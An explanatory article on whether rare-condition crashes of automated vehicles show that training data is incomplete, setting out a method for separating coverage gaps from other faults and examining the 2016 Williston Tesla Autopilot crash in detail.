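# Rare-Condition Failures of Deployed Automated Vehicles as Evidence That Training Data Is Incomplete

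## Automated driving systems, their training data and the open-world argument

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least in some conditions, without a human watching the road. Robotaxis are the best-known vehicles with an ADS. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its driverless service to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

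Much of the software in an automated vehicle consists of models that learned from training data, which includes recordings of streets, other road users and human driving. When an automated vehicle crashes in an unusual situation, commentators tend to blame a gap in this data, and some conclude that there will always be gaps. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how the vehicle turns sensor readings into actions such as braking.

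### From sensor to brake

Suppose a car is driving itself down a city street at 40 km/h (25 mph) when a person pushing a loaded wheelbarrow steps into its lane 40 metres ahead and stops there. The car covers about 11 metres a second and needs roughly 12 metres to stop under firm braking (5 metres per second squared). That leaves the software about two and a half seconds to register the person and start braking.

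Waymo's vehicles sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. The sensors limit every later stage of the system, because no model can detect an object that left no trace in the sensor data.

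Neural networks then turn the signal into objects. Detection marks out the space that something occupies, usually as a box with a position, size and orientation. Classification attaches a label such as "pedestrian" or "car". The networks learn both tasks from sensor recordings that people have labelled by hand, as Jain, Del Pero and colleagues at Lyft's self-driving division explain in *Autonomy 2.0* (2021), their account of the usual design. Engineers choose the possible labels beforehand, and a person with a wheelbarrow may fit none of them well. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) gives the similar example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, whom a system with hand-made categories can misread.

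Tracking joins detections from successive moments into one object with a history, from which the software computes speed and heading. A learned detector often feeds a hand-written procedure that matches each new detection to an earlier one. If an object's label changes from "pedestrian" to "unknown" and back, whether the object keeps its history depends on how engineers wrote that procedure.

Prediction estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. Older systems used rules to extend its observed motion. Jain and colleagues write that by 2021, networks trained on recorded movements were replacing those rules.

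Planning, in the same account, was still mostly hand-written. Experts composed a cost function, in effect a weighted sum:

J = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Each c is a penalty for something such as harsh acceleration, passing close to another vehicle or breaking a traffic rule, and each w is the weight of that penalty. The planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest total. A controller converts this trajectory into steering and speed commands, and actuators apply the brakes.

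A car of that generation could therefore harm the person with the wheelbarrow because its detector had been trained on too few examples, or because someone had chosen a bad weight in its planner. Engineers fix a bad weight by editing the cost function, and more labelled images would not correct it.

The division between learned and handwritten parts has since shifted. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the change to a weakness of separate modules, where engineers may tune a detector to score well on measures that have little to do with good driving. End-to-end systems avoid this by training the whole chain together to produce good final driving behaviour. Waymo's current design is a hybrid. As Waymo describes it in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), learned models handle every step from merging sensor data to proposing a trajectory,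 but they also produce explicit objects and road layouts along the way. A separate onboard layer, which Waymo also calls AI-based, checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, published by Understanding AI, argues that the popular contrast between a Waymo full of handwritten rules and a Tesla that learns everything is greatly exaggerated.

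More of an automated driving system depends on training data in 2026 than at the time of the earliest well-known crashes, so a diagnosis of a 2016 car's failure may not apply to a current car.

### What the models learn from

A training condition is a kind of object, behaviour, lighting or road state that the training examples contain, or some combination of these. Combinations are harder to cover, since a data set may include many pedestrians and many night scenes but nobody pushing a wheelbarrow in the dark.

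A rare condition is one that vehicles meet so seldom per mile that ordinary driving data holds few or no examples of it. Jain and colleagues cite a rate of roughly five crashes per million miles in the United States, and estimate that a developer would probably need hundreds of millions of miles of data to observe the rare events. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. A condition that arises once in 100 million miles would have occurred about twice in that distance, giving a model few examples to learn from.

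Mileage is no longer the only source of training data. Waymo uses a program it calls the Critic to flag poor driving in its logs, then generates better alternatives for those moments and trains on them. Its simulator can take a real scene and change the weather or the time of day. The company also interprets unusual scenes with a vision-language model, which learned from text and images well beyond driving. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road where the lanes ahead are physically clear, and the model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. This complicates any claim that a condition was "missing from the training data", because a burning car may be absent from a company's driving logs but well represented in the pictures that the vision-language model learned from.

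### Who is driving, and where

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. SAE calls this partial driving automation, but it is commonly known as driver assistance. The supervising human is the driver, even when not paying attention. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged, so it counts as an automated driving system (ADS). Level 3 still needs a person who can take over on request. Level 4 doesn't need that person within a limited set of conditions, and Level 5 removes those limits.

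A Level 4 system therefore needs a fallback state for when it cannot or should not continue. SAE International calls this the minimal risk condition, which it defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Under this definition, stopping in the current lane may be enough, or the vehicle may first have to move out of traffic.

Companies usually develop Level 4 systems with a human operator in the driver's seat, ready to intervene. SAE International classifies systems by design intent, so a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with an operator on board, even though it looks much like a car with driver assistance. In a driverless service, everyone on board is a passenger. A remote worker may advise the system when it gets stuck, for instance by suggesting a way around roadworks, but the system still does the driving. When a supervised vehicle crashes, the explanation has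 to cover both what the software did and why the operator did not step in.

Systems at Levels 1 to 4 also have an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to operate. SAE's examples include a vehicle for use only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. The ODD also limits what the training data needs to cover. For example, a robotaxi that serves only a desert city does not need examples of snowploughs.

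An operational design domain (ODD) does not narrow very far what the training data must cover. An ODD of "city streets, dry weather, up to 40 km/h" includes a person with a wheelbarrow, even though it doesn't mention wheelbarrows. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), an ODD can only be a coarse description of the relevant part of the world. Developers therefore cannot specify the content of their data in detail either. They have to record widely in real traffic and rely on the recordings to include the details that the ODD leaves out. The description can be less coarse in some settings. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) also rejects the idea of a complete ODD, but allows that on highways engineers know all the typical objects and how they typically behave.

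### Unsafe with nothing broken

The car safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a dead sensor or a software fault. But a car may fail to brake for a wheelbarrow even though every part is working as designed. For such cases, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a companion standard in June 2022, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

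A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming either in what the designers specified or in how well the technology performs. The draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* that ISO circulated in 2021 gives an example of a specification shortcoming, a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives an example of a performance shortcoming, an object detector that misses too many obstacles. Either kind can have no effect for years until a particular combination of circumstances, called a triggering condition, brings it out, perhaps a wheelbarrow at dusk.

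A detector can have a performance insufficiency because it was trained on too few examples, because its camera has poor resolution, or because its network is too small for the task. A manufacturer that admits to a functional insufficiency is therefore not necessarily admitting that its training data was incomplete.

ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains (SOTIF is the standard's usual abbreviation). Older descriptions, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) among them, use "safe" and "unsafe" for the same split. For the wheelbarrow the areas would look like this:

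| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: engineers have tested the scene, and the car brakes | Area 2: engineers have tested the scene, and the car sometimes fails to brake |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has thought of the scene, but the car would brake anyway | Area 3: nobody has thought of the scene, and the car would not brake |

Area 4 is easy to overlook. It covers conditions that are missing from the training data but cause no harm, because they resemble enough of the training examples for the network to respond correctly.

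According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024), the standard requires engineers to reduce the risk from unknown scenarios to an acceptable level and to support that with statistical testing. It does not require them to remove every scenario from area 3. The paper adds that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not how dangerous they are. A thousand unknown scenarios that almost never occur may matter less than one that occurs weekly.

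### The argument, and the crashes people cite for it

According to the open-world argument, no one can prove that a training set covers all the conditions that matter. To do so, a developer would have to check the set against a list of every condition that a vehicle may meet. No one can write that list, because public roads are open to anyone and anything and change over time.

Engineers generally accept that they cannot identify every driving situation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats listing them all as impossible, and Waymo concedes that it cannot find every edge case on the road, which is one reason it simulates them.

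People who illustrate the argument with real crashes usually cite three. In May 2016, a Tesla under Level 2 driver assistance hit the trailer of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with an operator on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road.

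The usual inference from a strange scene to missing training data requires checking both whether the scene was strange and whether the data was missing. Some of the scenes are less strange than their reputation suggests. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Williston crash, reported that the weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was behind the car. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), it gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation.

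A crash in an unusual scene does little to show that the training data was incomplete, because other faults could have caused it. If an automated car hits a person with a wheelbarrow, the training data may have contained no wheelbarrows. But low sun may have washed out the camera image, the tracking software may have kept discarding the object's history, or a weight in the planner may have favoured a smooth ride over an early stop. A bystander's video would look the same in every case. Only the first explanation would be evidence of incomplete data, and companies seldom publish their training sets. Outsiders have to work out the cause from investigators' reports, recall filings and whatever the company changed afterwards.

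## When a failure counts as evidence that training data was incomplete

No training set contains everything, so pointing out that an automated vehicle's training data was incomplete does not by itself explain a crash. The claim is useful only when someone identifies what the data needed to contain and shows that its absence contributed to the crash.

### Complete for a purpose

Under AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learned components, developers write requirements for their data, including one for completeness. They choose measurable dimensions of driving conditions and state how much of each the data must cover. For a car that will drive at all hours, lighting is an obvious dimension, and the developers might require recordings in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under city street lamps. Data that covers all four meets that requirement. If snow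 matters too, the developers have to add it as another dimension.

In December 2024 ISO, which also publishes ISO 21448, added a specification for AI in cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). Engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm paraphrase its data requirements in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) and list completeness as one of nine properties. A complete data set covers the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. Their two examples of incomplete sets are one with few images of obstacles close to the car and one with no night scenes even though the car is meant to drive at night.

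The EU's AI Act puts a similar idea into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data sets behind a high-risk AI system must be "complete in view of the intended purpose", though only "to the best extent possible". They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Article 10 doesn't bind carmakers directly. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains that only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to AI in vehicles that go through type approval, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, doesn't list Article 10 among them. Article 10 can still affect cars indirectly, because new EU vehicle-safety rules on AI must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account", according to the European Commission's *Article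 109* page.

AMLAS measures the completeness of data against dimensions that the developer has chosen, ISO/PAS 8800 against an input space and a set of dangerous scenarios, and the AI Act against the intended purpose. None of them defines completeness without such a reference. A shuttle that runs only in daylight can therefore have complete data without any night recordings. If its operator then runs it after dark and it hits a cyclist, the data does lack night scenes, but the mistake was the decision to run the shuttle at night.

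Completeness also differs from balance, which *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) treats as internal to the data set, for example whether it has similar numbers of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Completeness depends on how well the data set covers the world in which the system will work, including combinations of features. The paper's example of an incomplete set is a collection of animal pictures in which the type of animal is correlated with the background. If every cow in the set stands on grass, a network trained on it may miss a cow on a beach, even though the set includes other pictures of beaches.

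### How finely to describe a condition

Suppose a robotaxi drives through a line of traffic cones that slants across its lane. The company points out that its training data has 20,000 clips of construction zones. A critic replies that none of them shows this layout of cones. Both may be right, because they describe the condition at different levels of detail.

The number of conditions grows quickly as engineers describe them in more detail. If they describe a construction zone by which lane is closed (three options), the type of marker (three), the lighting (three), whether the road is wet (two) and whether a worker is directing traffic (two), there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. If they also distinguish ten layouts of markers, there are 1,080. The 20,000 clips would average about 19 per combination, but most clips will come from dry days, and some combinations will have none.

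The same problem arises with aircraft. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) counts a data set as complete when it covers all relevant combinations of operating conditions "to the required degree", but engineers still have to decide which combinations are relevant and what degree to require.

Whether a crash happened in a condition that the training data lacked depends on how specifically the condition is described. Every crash qualifies if the description is detailed enough to make each scene unique, and none does if it is as broad as "a road with something on it." The relevant level of detail is the one that distinguishes conditions in which the system performs differently.

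If the car handles most layouts that were absent from its training data, the absence of one more layout does little to explain a failure. If it fails at slanted lines of markers by day and by night, with cones and with barrels, the condition is "a slanted line of markers", and the light and the type of marker are irrelevant. An investigator should settle the description of the condition before counting training examples, because adding enough details can always bring the count to zero.

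### Six causes of one collision

Suppose an automated car hits a ladder that has fallen off a truck and lies across the lane. At least six different faults could cause the collision.

With a coverage gap, the training data contains no ladders on the road, or too few for the model to learn to recognize them. The camera and lidar both capture the ladder clearly, but the network classifies it as road markings.

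A specification gap exists when the designers never required the system to handle the condition. For example, they may have built a highway feature that brakes only for vehicles. A specification gap often leads to a coverage gap, since people tend to collect data on what they have decided the system must handle. But a specification gap can also occur without a coverage gap. A training set could contain thousands of ladders, and the car would still not stop for one if nobody had decided that it should.

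A representation gap means that the system's categories or assumptions cannot express what is happening, whatever data it is given. For example, two people might carry the ladder across the street, one at each end, when the software has a category for pedestrians but none for things they carry. It would represent the scene as two pedestrians with free space between them, and the car would steer toward that space. More recordings of people with ladders would not help, because they would also be labeled as two pedestrians with free space between them.

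When a failure comes from a sensing limit, the sensor signal lacks the information the car needs, so no training example could supply it. The ladder might lie just beyond the crest of a hill, where no sensor on the car can detect it in time. Driving more slowly over the crest would help, and mounting a sensor higher might too.

In a decision failure, the system detects the ladder in time but chooses the wrong action, perhaps because its planner penalizes hard braking more than driving over a low object. A decision failure can also be a coverage gap if the planner is a trained network. For example, a planner that learned from recordings of human driving may choose badly because too few of them show drivers stopping for debris.

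A regression is a software change that breaks behaviour that worked before. For example, last month's version may have stopped for ladders, but an update meant to reduce needless braking at puddles then made the car less sensitive to flat objects. The term describes a fault's history, so a regression can also belong to one of the other categories. If engineers dropped the ladder images when they rebuilt the training set, the regression is also a coverage gap, which they had previously closed.

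Several of these faults can be present at once. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each of 41 cases from a public database of AI incidents of all kinds. Some of those labels were educated guesses, but an investigator who stops at the first plausible cause will probably miss others.

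### Four questions

Four questions help to separate a coverage gap from its rivals:

1. Was the condition in the training data?
2. Did the system detect it?
3. Would more examples have changed the output that mattered?
4. Did the developers already know of the condition?

Whether a condition was in the training data is a matter of degree and depends on how specifically the condition is described. A coverage gap requires the condition to be absent from the data, or at least scarce, but that is not enough, because networks often respond correctly to things that were not in their training data.

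Whether the car detected the obstacle helps to locate the fault. If the logs show that the car detected a ladder and located it correctly four seconds before impact, a lack of ladder images in the training data is a poor explanation for the crash. The fault must lie later, in prediction, planning or control, although a trained model at one of those stages could have its own coverage gap. If the logs show no obstacle, the cause could be a coverage gap or a sensing limit.

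The most important question is whether more examples would have changed the output that mattered. That output is the one that had to be different to prevent the harm, usually a braking or steering command. Extra ladder images might raise the detector's confidence from 60% to 90% without making the car brake any earlier, in which case they would not have prevented the crash.

Accident investigators already reason this way. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) calls something a contributing factor if the accident would probably not have happened, or would have been less serious, without it. According to its *Investigation report terminology*, investigators test separately whether the factor existed and whether it influenced the accident. A search of the training set can show that a gap existed, but showing that the gap influenced the accident requires working out what the car would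 have done with better data.

A coverage gap exists whether or not the developers knew about it, but their knowledge changes what the gap is evidence of. If they had never thought of ladders, the crash is an example of a condition they did not anticipate. If ladders had been on their list for two years and nobody had collected the data, the developers failed to act on a known problem, and the crash is weak support for the idea that nobody can list the conditions in advance.

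### Testing the ladder case

Suppose the developer searches the 10 million frames in its training set and finds a ladder on the road in three of them. At ten frames a second, these could be 0.3 seconds of footage of a single ladder. The condition is in the data, but it is rare enough to make a coverage gap plausible. The network may also have learned to detect ladders well from training on planks, pipes and fences.

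The car's planner ignores objects below a minimum height so that the car doesn't brake for flattened cartons. The engineers therefore try two changes. In one, they add 5,000 labelled frames of many different ladders, which raises the share of ladder frames from 0.00003% to about 0.05%, and retrain the detector. In the other, they keep the old detector and lower the minimum height. They test each version, and a version with both changes, in 1,000 scenes with ladders. The original car stops in 40 of them.

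Here are four results they might get, in invented numbers of stops per 1,000 scenes:

| 5,000 examples added | Braking rule changed | Both changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 930 | 45 | 935 | Coverage gap |
| 50 | 940 | 945 | Decision failure |
| 45 | 50 | 930 | Coverage gap and decision failure, each sufficient for the crash |
| 50 | 45 | 55 | Something else, such as a sensing limit or a representation gap |

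If the new examples raise the number of stops to 930 and the new rule does almost nothing because the ladders were already tall enough to pass it, the detector was missing ladders because it lacked training data. If only the new rule helps, the old detector was finding the ladders and the planner was discarding them. In that case, having ladders in only three of 10 million training frames had little to do with the crash.

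The case with two sufficient causes is harder. Here the detector misses the ladder, and the planner would have ignored it anyway. Preventing the crash would require both more training examples for the detector and a change to the planner's rule. Someone who considered each fix separately would find that neither prevents the crash, and might wrongly conclude that neither fault mattered. The crash still counts as evidence of a coverage gap, even though more data alone would not have prevented it.

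For a fair test, the test scenes must be independent of the training examples. Abbaspour and colleagues warn against splitting consecutive video frames between the two sets, or taking all the data from the same streets, because good results may then reflect familiarity with particular scenes. The engineers should also retrain a control version with 5,000 ordinary frames, because retraining can change a network's behaviour whatever the new images contain. They should also count needless stops, because if the lower minimum height makes the car brake for every carton, they cannot conclude that the old minimum was a mistake.

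*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* points out that adding data changes the mix of combinations in a data set, which invalidates any earlier completeness check. The engineers who added 5,000 ladders would therefore have to check the rest of their coverage again.

### What outsiders can observe

Almost nobody outside the company can run this experiment, because outsiders don't have the training set. They can read recall reports, in which manufacturers in the United States describe a safety defect, its history and its remedy. Waymo has also released some of its recordings to researchers as the Waymo Open Dataset, but a condition missing from that sample may be common in the data Waymo hasn't released.

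This makes some of the four questions much easier to answer than others. An investigator with access to the vehicle's logs can often say whether it detected the object. A timeline may show what the developers knew, for instance if they recorded six near misses with ladders in March and the crash happened in June. But outsiders can rarely say what was in the training data unless the company tells them, and they usually have to infer whether more examples would have helped.

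Pittaras and McGregor had the same difficulty. They marked each label as "known" or "potential", and 49% were known. That figure includes labels for the system's intended purpose, which is nearly always public. If all of those were known, only about 39% of the labels for the technology and the causes of failure combined were known.

The remedy a company chooses does not by itself show what caused a failure, because the same remedy can fit several causes. A company with a coverage gap in its training data may add a braking rule because that is quicker than collecting data, or keep its cars off certain roads while it works on a better fix. A company with a badly designed rule may retrain its network to compensate. Many updates also contain several changes at once, so even a clear improvement doesn't show which change was responsible.

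Some invented numbers show how little a remedy may reveal. Say that an outsider starts out thinking that a coverage gap is 50% likely. Companies retrain their models after 90% of failures with a coverage gap, but also after 60% of other failures, because retraining is routine. On learning that the company retrained, the outsider should revise the probability to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

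The news raises the estimate from 50% to 60%. A remedy would be much stronger evidence if the company reported that new training examples alone had fixed the fault in independent tests.

### Three grades of confidence

Because the evidence is so uneven, a verdict on a crash should include a confidence level. The thresholds here are based on the ATSB's scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

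- High confidence (about 90% or more): logs, tests or a specific account from the developer show how the failure happened and rule out the main alternatives.
- Moderate confidence (about 66% to 90%): the record favours one explanation, but at least one step in it is an inference.
- Low confidence (below about 66%): the explanation fits the record, but another fits it about as well, or too little is public to tell.

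These percentages are rough guides. The ATSB itself says that choosing the right expression is usually a matter of judgement, not of precise measurement.

The grade should come with a description of the evidence behind it. The ATSB's 2008 report *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* separates the standard of proof (how likely a finding must be) from the standard of evidence (the amount and quality of evidence an investigator needs before accepting that likelihood). Two people may both call a coverage gap 70% likely when one has read the vehicle's logs and the other has read only a press release.

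Long explanations need particular care because each link adds uncertainty. The ATSB judges each factor by its link to the next one, which helps it find safety problems far removed from the accident. In the ladder case, the chain might be that nobody required the car to handle ladders, so nobody collected examples, so the detector missed one, so the car hit it. If each of those three links is 70% likely given the one before, the whole chain is only about 34% likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which would justify low confidence in the full explanation even though each link would justify moderate confidence.

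Each confidence grade therefore applies to a single claim, and one crash can involve several claims. Logs may justify high confidence that a car detected the ladder, while it remains a guess that its planner was trained on too few examples of drivers stopping for debris. Low confidence in a coverage gap does not mean that the data was complete. The ATSB similarly notes that when it does not list a factor as contributing to an accident, often there was too little evidence to decide.

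## The 2016 Tesla crash near Williston: a crossing truck the system was not designed to detect

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway in Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's path towards a side road. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver.

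Neither the driver nor the car had braked, but only the car's failure could involve missing training data.

### Ten seconds of open road

The highway is straight here, but it crests a low rise 1,132 feet (345 metres) before the intersection. At 74 mph, the car covered that distance in 10.4 seconds. The NTSB took this as the longest time the two drivers could have had to see and respond to each other, and concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash.

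The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, reconstructed the crash itself and found that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds. The truck did not block the lane for all of that time. Autopilot's cruise control could brake at up to 0.5 g, enough to stop the car from 74 mph in roughly 110 metres. At that speed the car covered 110 metres in a little over three seconds, so even a fairly late detection would have left room to stop.

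The car's logs contain no sign that it detected the truck. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but neither activated. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact.

Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%. It displayed a "Hold Steering Wheel" message seven times and followed it with a chime six times. The driver always responded before the second, louder chime. The car measured engagement by the turning force on the steering wheel. The NTSB called this a poor measure because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Investigators could not determine why the driver was inattentive.

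### Two sensors that had to agree

The car used one camera and one radar to detect objects ahead. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE16-007, on 28 June 2016. According to its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), both sensor systems were designed for collisions with the rear of another vehicle. The car would brake automatically only if the camera and radar data agreed. The camera system ran on a chip from the supplier Mobileye and classified objects using a large data set of images of the backs of vehicles.

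Tesla had also built a feature for obstacles that did not look like a vehicle. In a statement published in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system*, the company said that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for anything that interrupted the ground ahead of the car, if the radar signal was consistent with it. The NTSB likewise reports that both the camera and the radar had to detect an unclassified object before the car would brake for it.

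Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real obstacles. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle at one road sign in 1,000 and correctly reports 95% of real obstacles, and their errors are independent. The rule then cuts false alarms to one sign in a million but also cuts the detection rate to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

A crossing truck is a hard case for the radar, which measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. A trailer moving sideways approaches only at the car's own speed, as a bridge or road sign does. In Carrier Management, the safety researcher Philip Koopman explains that the radars in cars with automatic braking can't distinguish very well between a road sign and a stopped vehicle, and that braking for every object ahead would cause endless false alarms. More than 80 drivers of one Nissan model had complained to regulators about false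 braking.

### The white trailer and the bright sky

The best-known explanation of the crash comes from a statement Tesla published on 30 June 2016. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology* quotes its central claim, that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky." A day later, DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported more specifically that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky, and WRAL TechWire attributed this version to the government as well as to Tesla.

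Tesla's next statement, in Electrek, added radar to the explanation. It said that the high, white side of the truck, together with a radar signature that "would have looked very similar to an overhead sign", had kept the brakes from activating. Four weeks later, Tesla's engineers were still considering two main theories, a person familiar with a private briefing for Senate staff told the Associated Press in *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016). In both theories the camera missed the truck, and either the radar missed it too or the computer dismissed the radar signal as false. Neither theory requires the sky to have been bright.

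The camera's images could have shown whether the bright-sky account was right, but those investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an unrelated earlier event. The other evidence gives the account little support. The sun was high and behind the Tesla, and a witness who was following the truck, and therefore driving toward the sun, said that glare was not a problem.

That testimony is evidence against glare, but a white trailer can have low contrast against a pale sky without glare. Sun from behind the car would even have lit the side of the trailer facing the camera. The testimony therefore doesn't rule out Tesla's account.

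NHTSA's track tests that August, on a similar Model S, hinted that lighting could affect the car's braking. *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes four trials within 21 minutes in which the Tesla, with cruise control off, followed a foam car at 25 mph until the foam car braked. When cloud covered the sun, the Tesla hit the foam car at 4.9 and 4.4 mph. When the sun was out and the foam car cast a shadow to one side, the Tesla hit it at 15.9 and 20.0 mph, and the automatic brakes did not activate. But in a later series at 35 mph, with cruise control and lane centring on, the Tesla braked late in only one of three trials, although the shadow was present in all three. The tests do not settle whether lighting played a role at Williston, because there were so few trials and they used cars ahead in the lane rather than trucks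 crossing it.

### Crossing traffic was outside the design

The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the car's system to identify a truck crossing its path, and that the system did not identify this one. If so, the car might well also have failed to brake for a dark trailer on an overcast day.

Within days of the news, Mobileye had also said, in a statement in Electrek, that current automatic emergency braking was a technology for avoiding rear-end collisions and was not designed to act on a vehicle crossing from the side. The company planned to add, in 2018, detection of vehicles turning across the car's path. In September, Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said that Autopilot was "not designed to cover all possible crash situations" safely (Tromans, 2016, *Autopilot supplier criticises Tesla for "pushing the envelope on safety"*).

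Research from well before the crash found the same limitation, so the evidence for it does not come only from companies, which have an obvious motive to describe a fatal failure as something their product was never meant to prevent. An NHTSA-sponsored project that began in 2007 developed tests for automatic braking, including one in which a vehicle crosses straight in front of the car. Its 2011 final report concluded that no configuration of the systems could respond reliably in that test. They usually recognised the crossing vehicle very late or not at all. The researchers also expected that making the systems respond to crossing traffic could cause more needless braking, and did not think carmakers would offer the feature soon.

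After Williston, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers whether automatic braking systems were now designed to brake for crossing vehicles. None said that its systems, up to model year 2016, were. Some had told their customers about this limitation. The Mercedes C300 manual, for example, stated that the system did not react to crossing traffic. Forkenbrock and colleagues note that Tesla's manual did not specify whether the Model S could.

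Forkenbrock and colleagues drove each car on a test track towards a target that either crossed straight ahead or turned left across its path. Whenever they timed the target to make a collision imminent, the car hit it. Neither car ever braked. The Tesla gave no warning, and the Mercedes sounded a warning in four trials, less than 0.9 seconds before impact. The target was a foam car about the size of a Smart ForTwo and the test cars never exceeded 35 mph, so the trials did not recreate the Williston crash. They do show that the Tesla's failure to respond to crossing vehicles was not limited to white trailers or highway speeds.

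NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017. It had identified no defect in the 43,781 cars covered and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. In the terms of ISO 21448, Williston was a hazard that involved no malfunction.

### A limit in the manual but not in the software

The NTSB points out that a car that cannot detect crossing traffic can still be reasonably safe on roads that have none. It says a manufacturer could limit the system's operational design domain (ODD) to roads that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, and prevent drivers from activating the system anywhere else.

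Tesla's owner's manual came close to setting such a limit. It said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for "highways and limited-access roads", and elsewhere that it was for highways where ramps limit access. US-27A has intersections and private driveways, so it was outside the ODD by the second description. But the car's software classed US-27A as a preferred road because it had a central divider, and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a divider and clear lane markings, which fits US-27A. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, called the manual's warning ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway.

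The NTSB concluded that the driver had been able to use Autopilot on roads it was not intended for. It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the Tesla driver's inattention. It cited as a contributing factor Autopilot's design, which had let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. The board recommended that makers of Level 2 systems restrict their use to the conditions the systems were designed for.

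Tesla responded mainly by placing stricter limits on drivers. An update in September 2016 shortened the time they could keep their hands off the wheel and disabled Autosteer after three ignored warnings. Drivers could still take their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes when following another car, and could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. According to Fortune (2016), Shashua said that Mobileye had reservations about Tesla boasting of Autopilot's abilities while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

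Enforcing a limit on the types of road where Autopilot could operate would probably have prevented this crash without any new training images, because Autopilot would not have been available on US-27A. The driver would have been steering, though he might still have been inattentive.

### Another crossing truck, before sunrise

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a semitrailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. As in the Williston crash, the car passed under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died. Neither the driver nor the car took evasive action.

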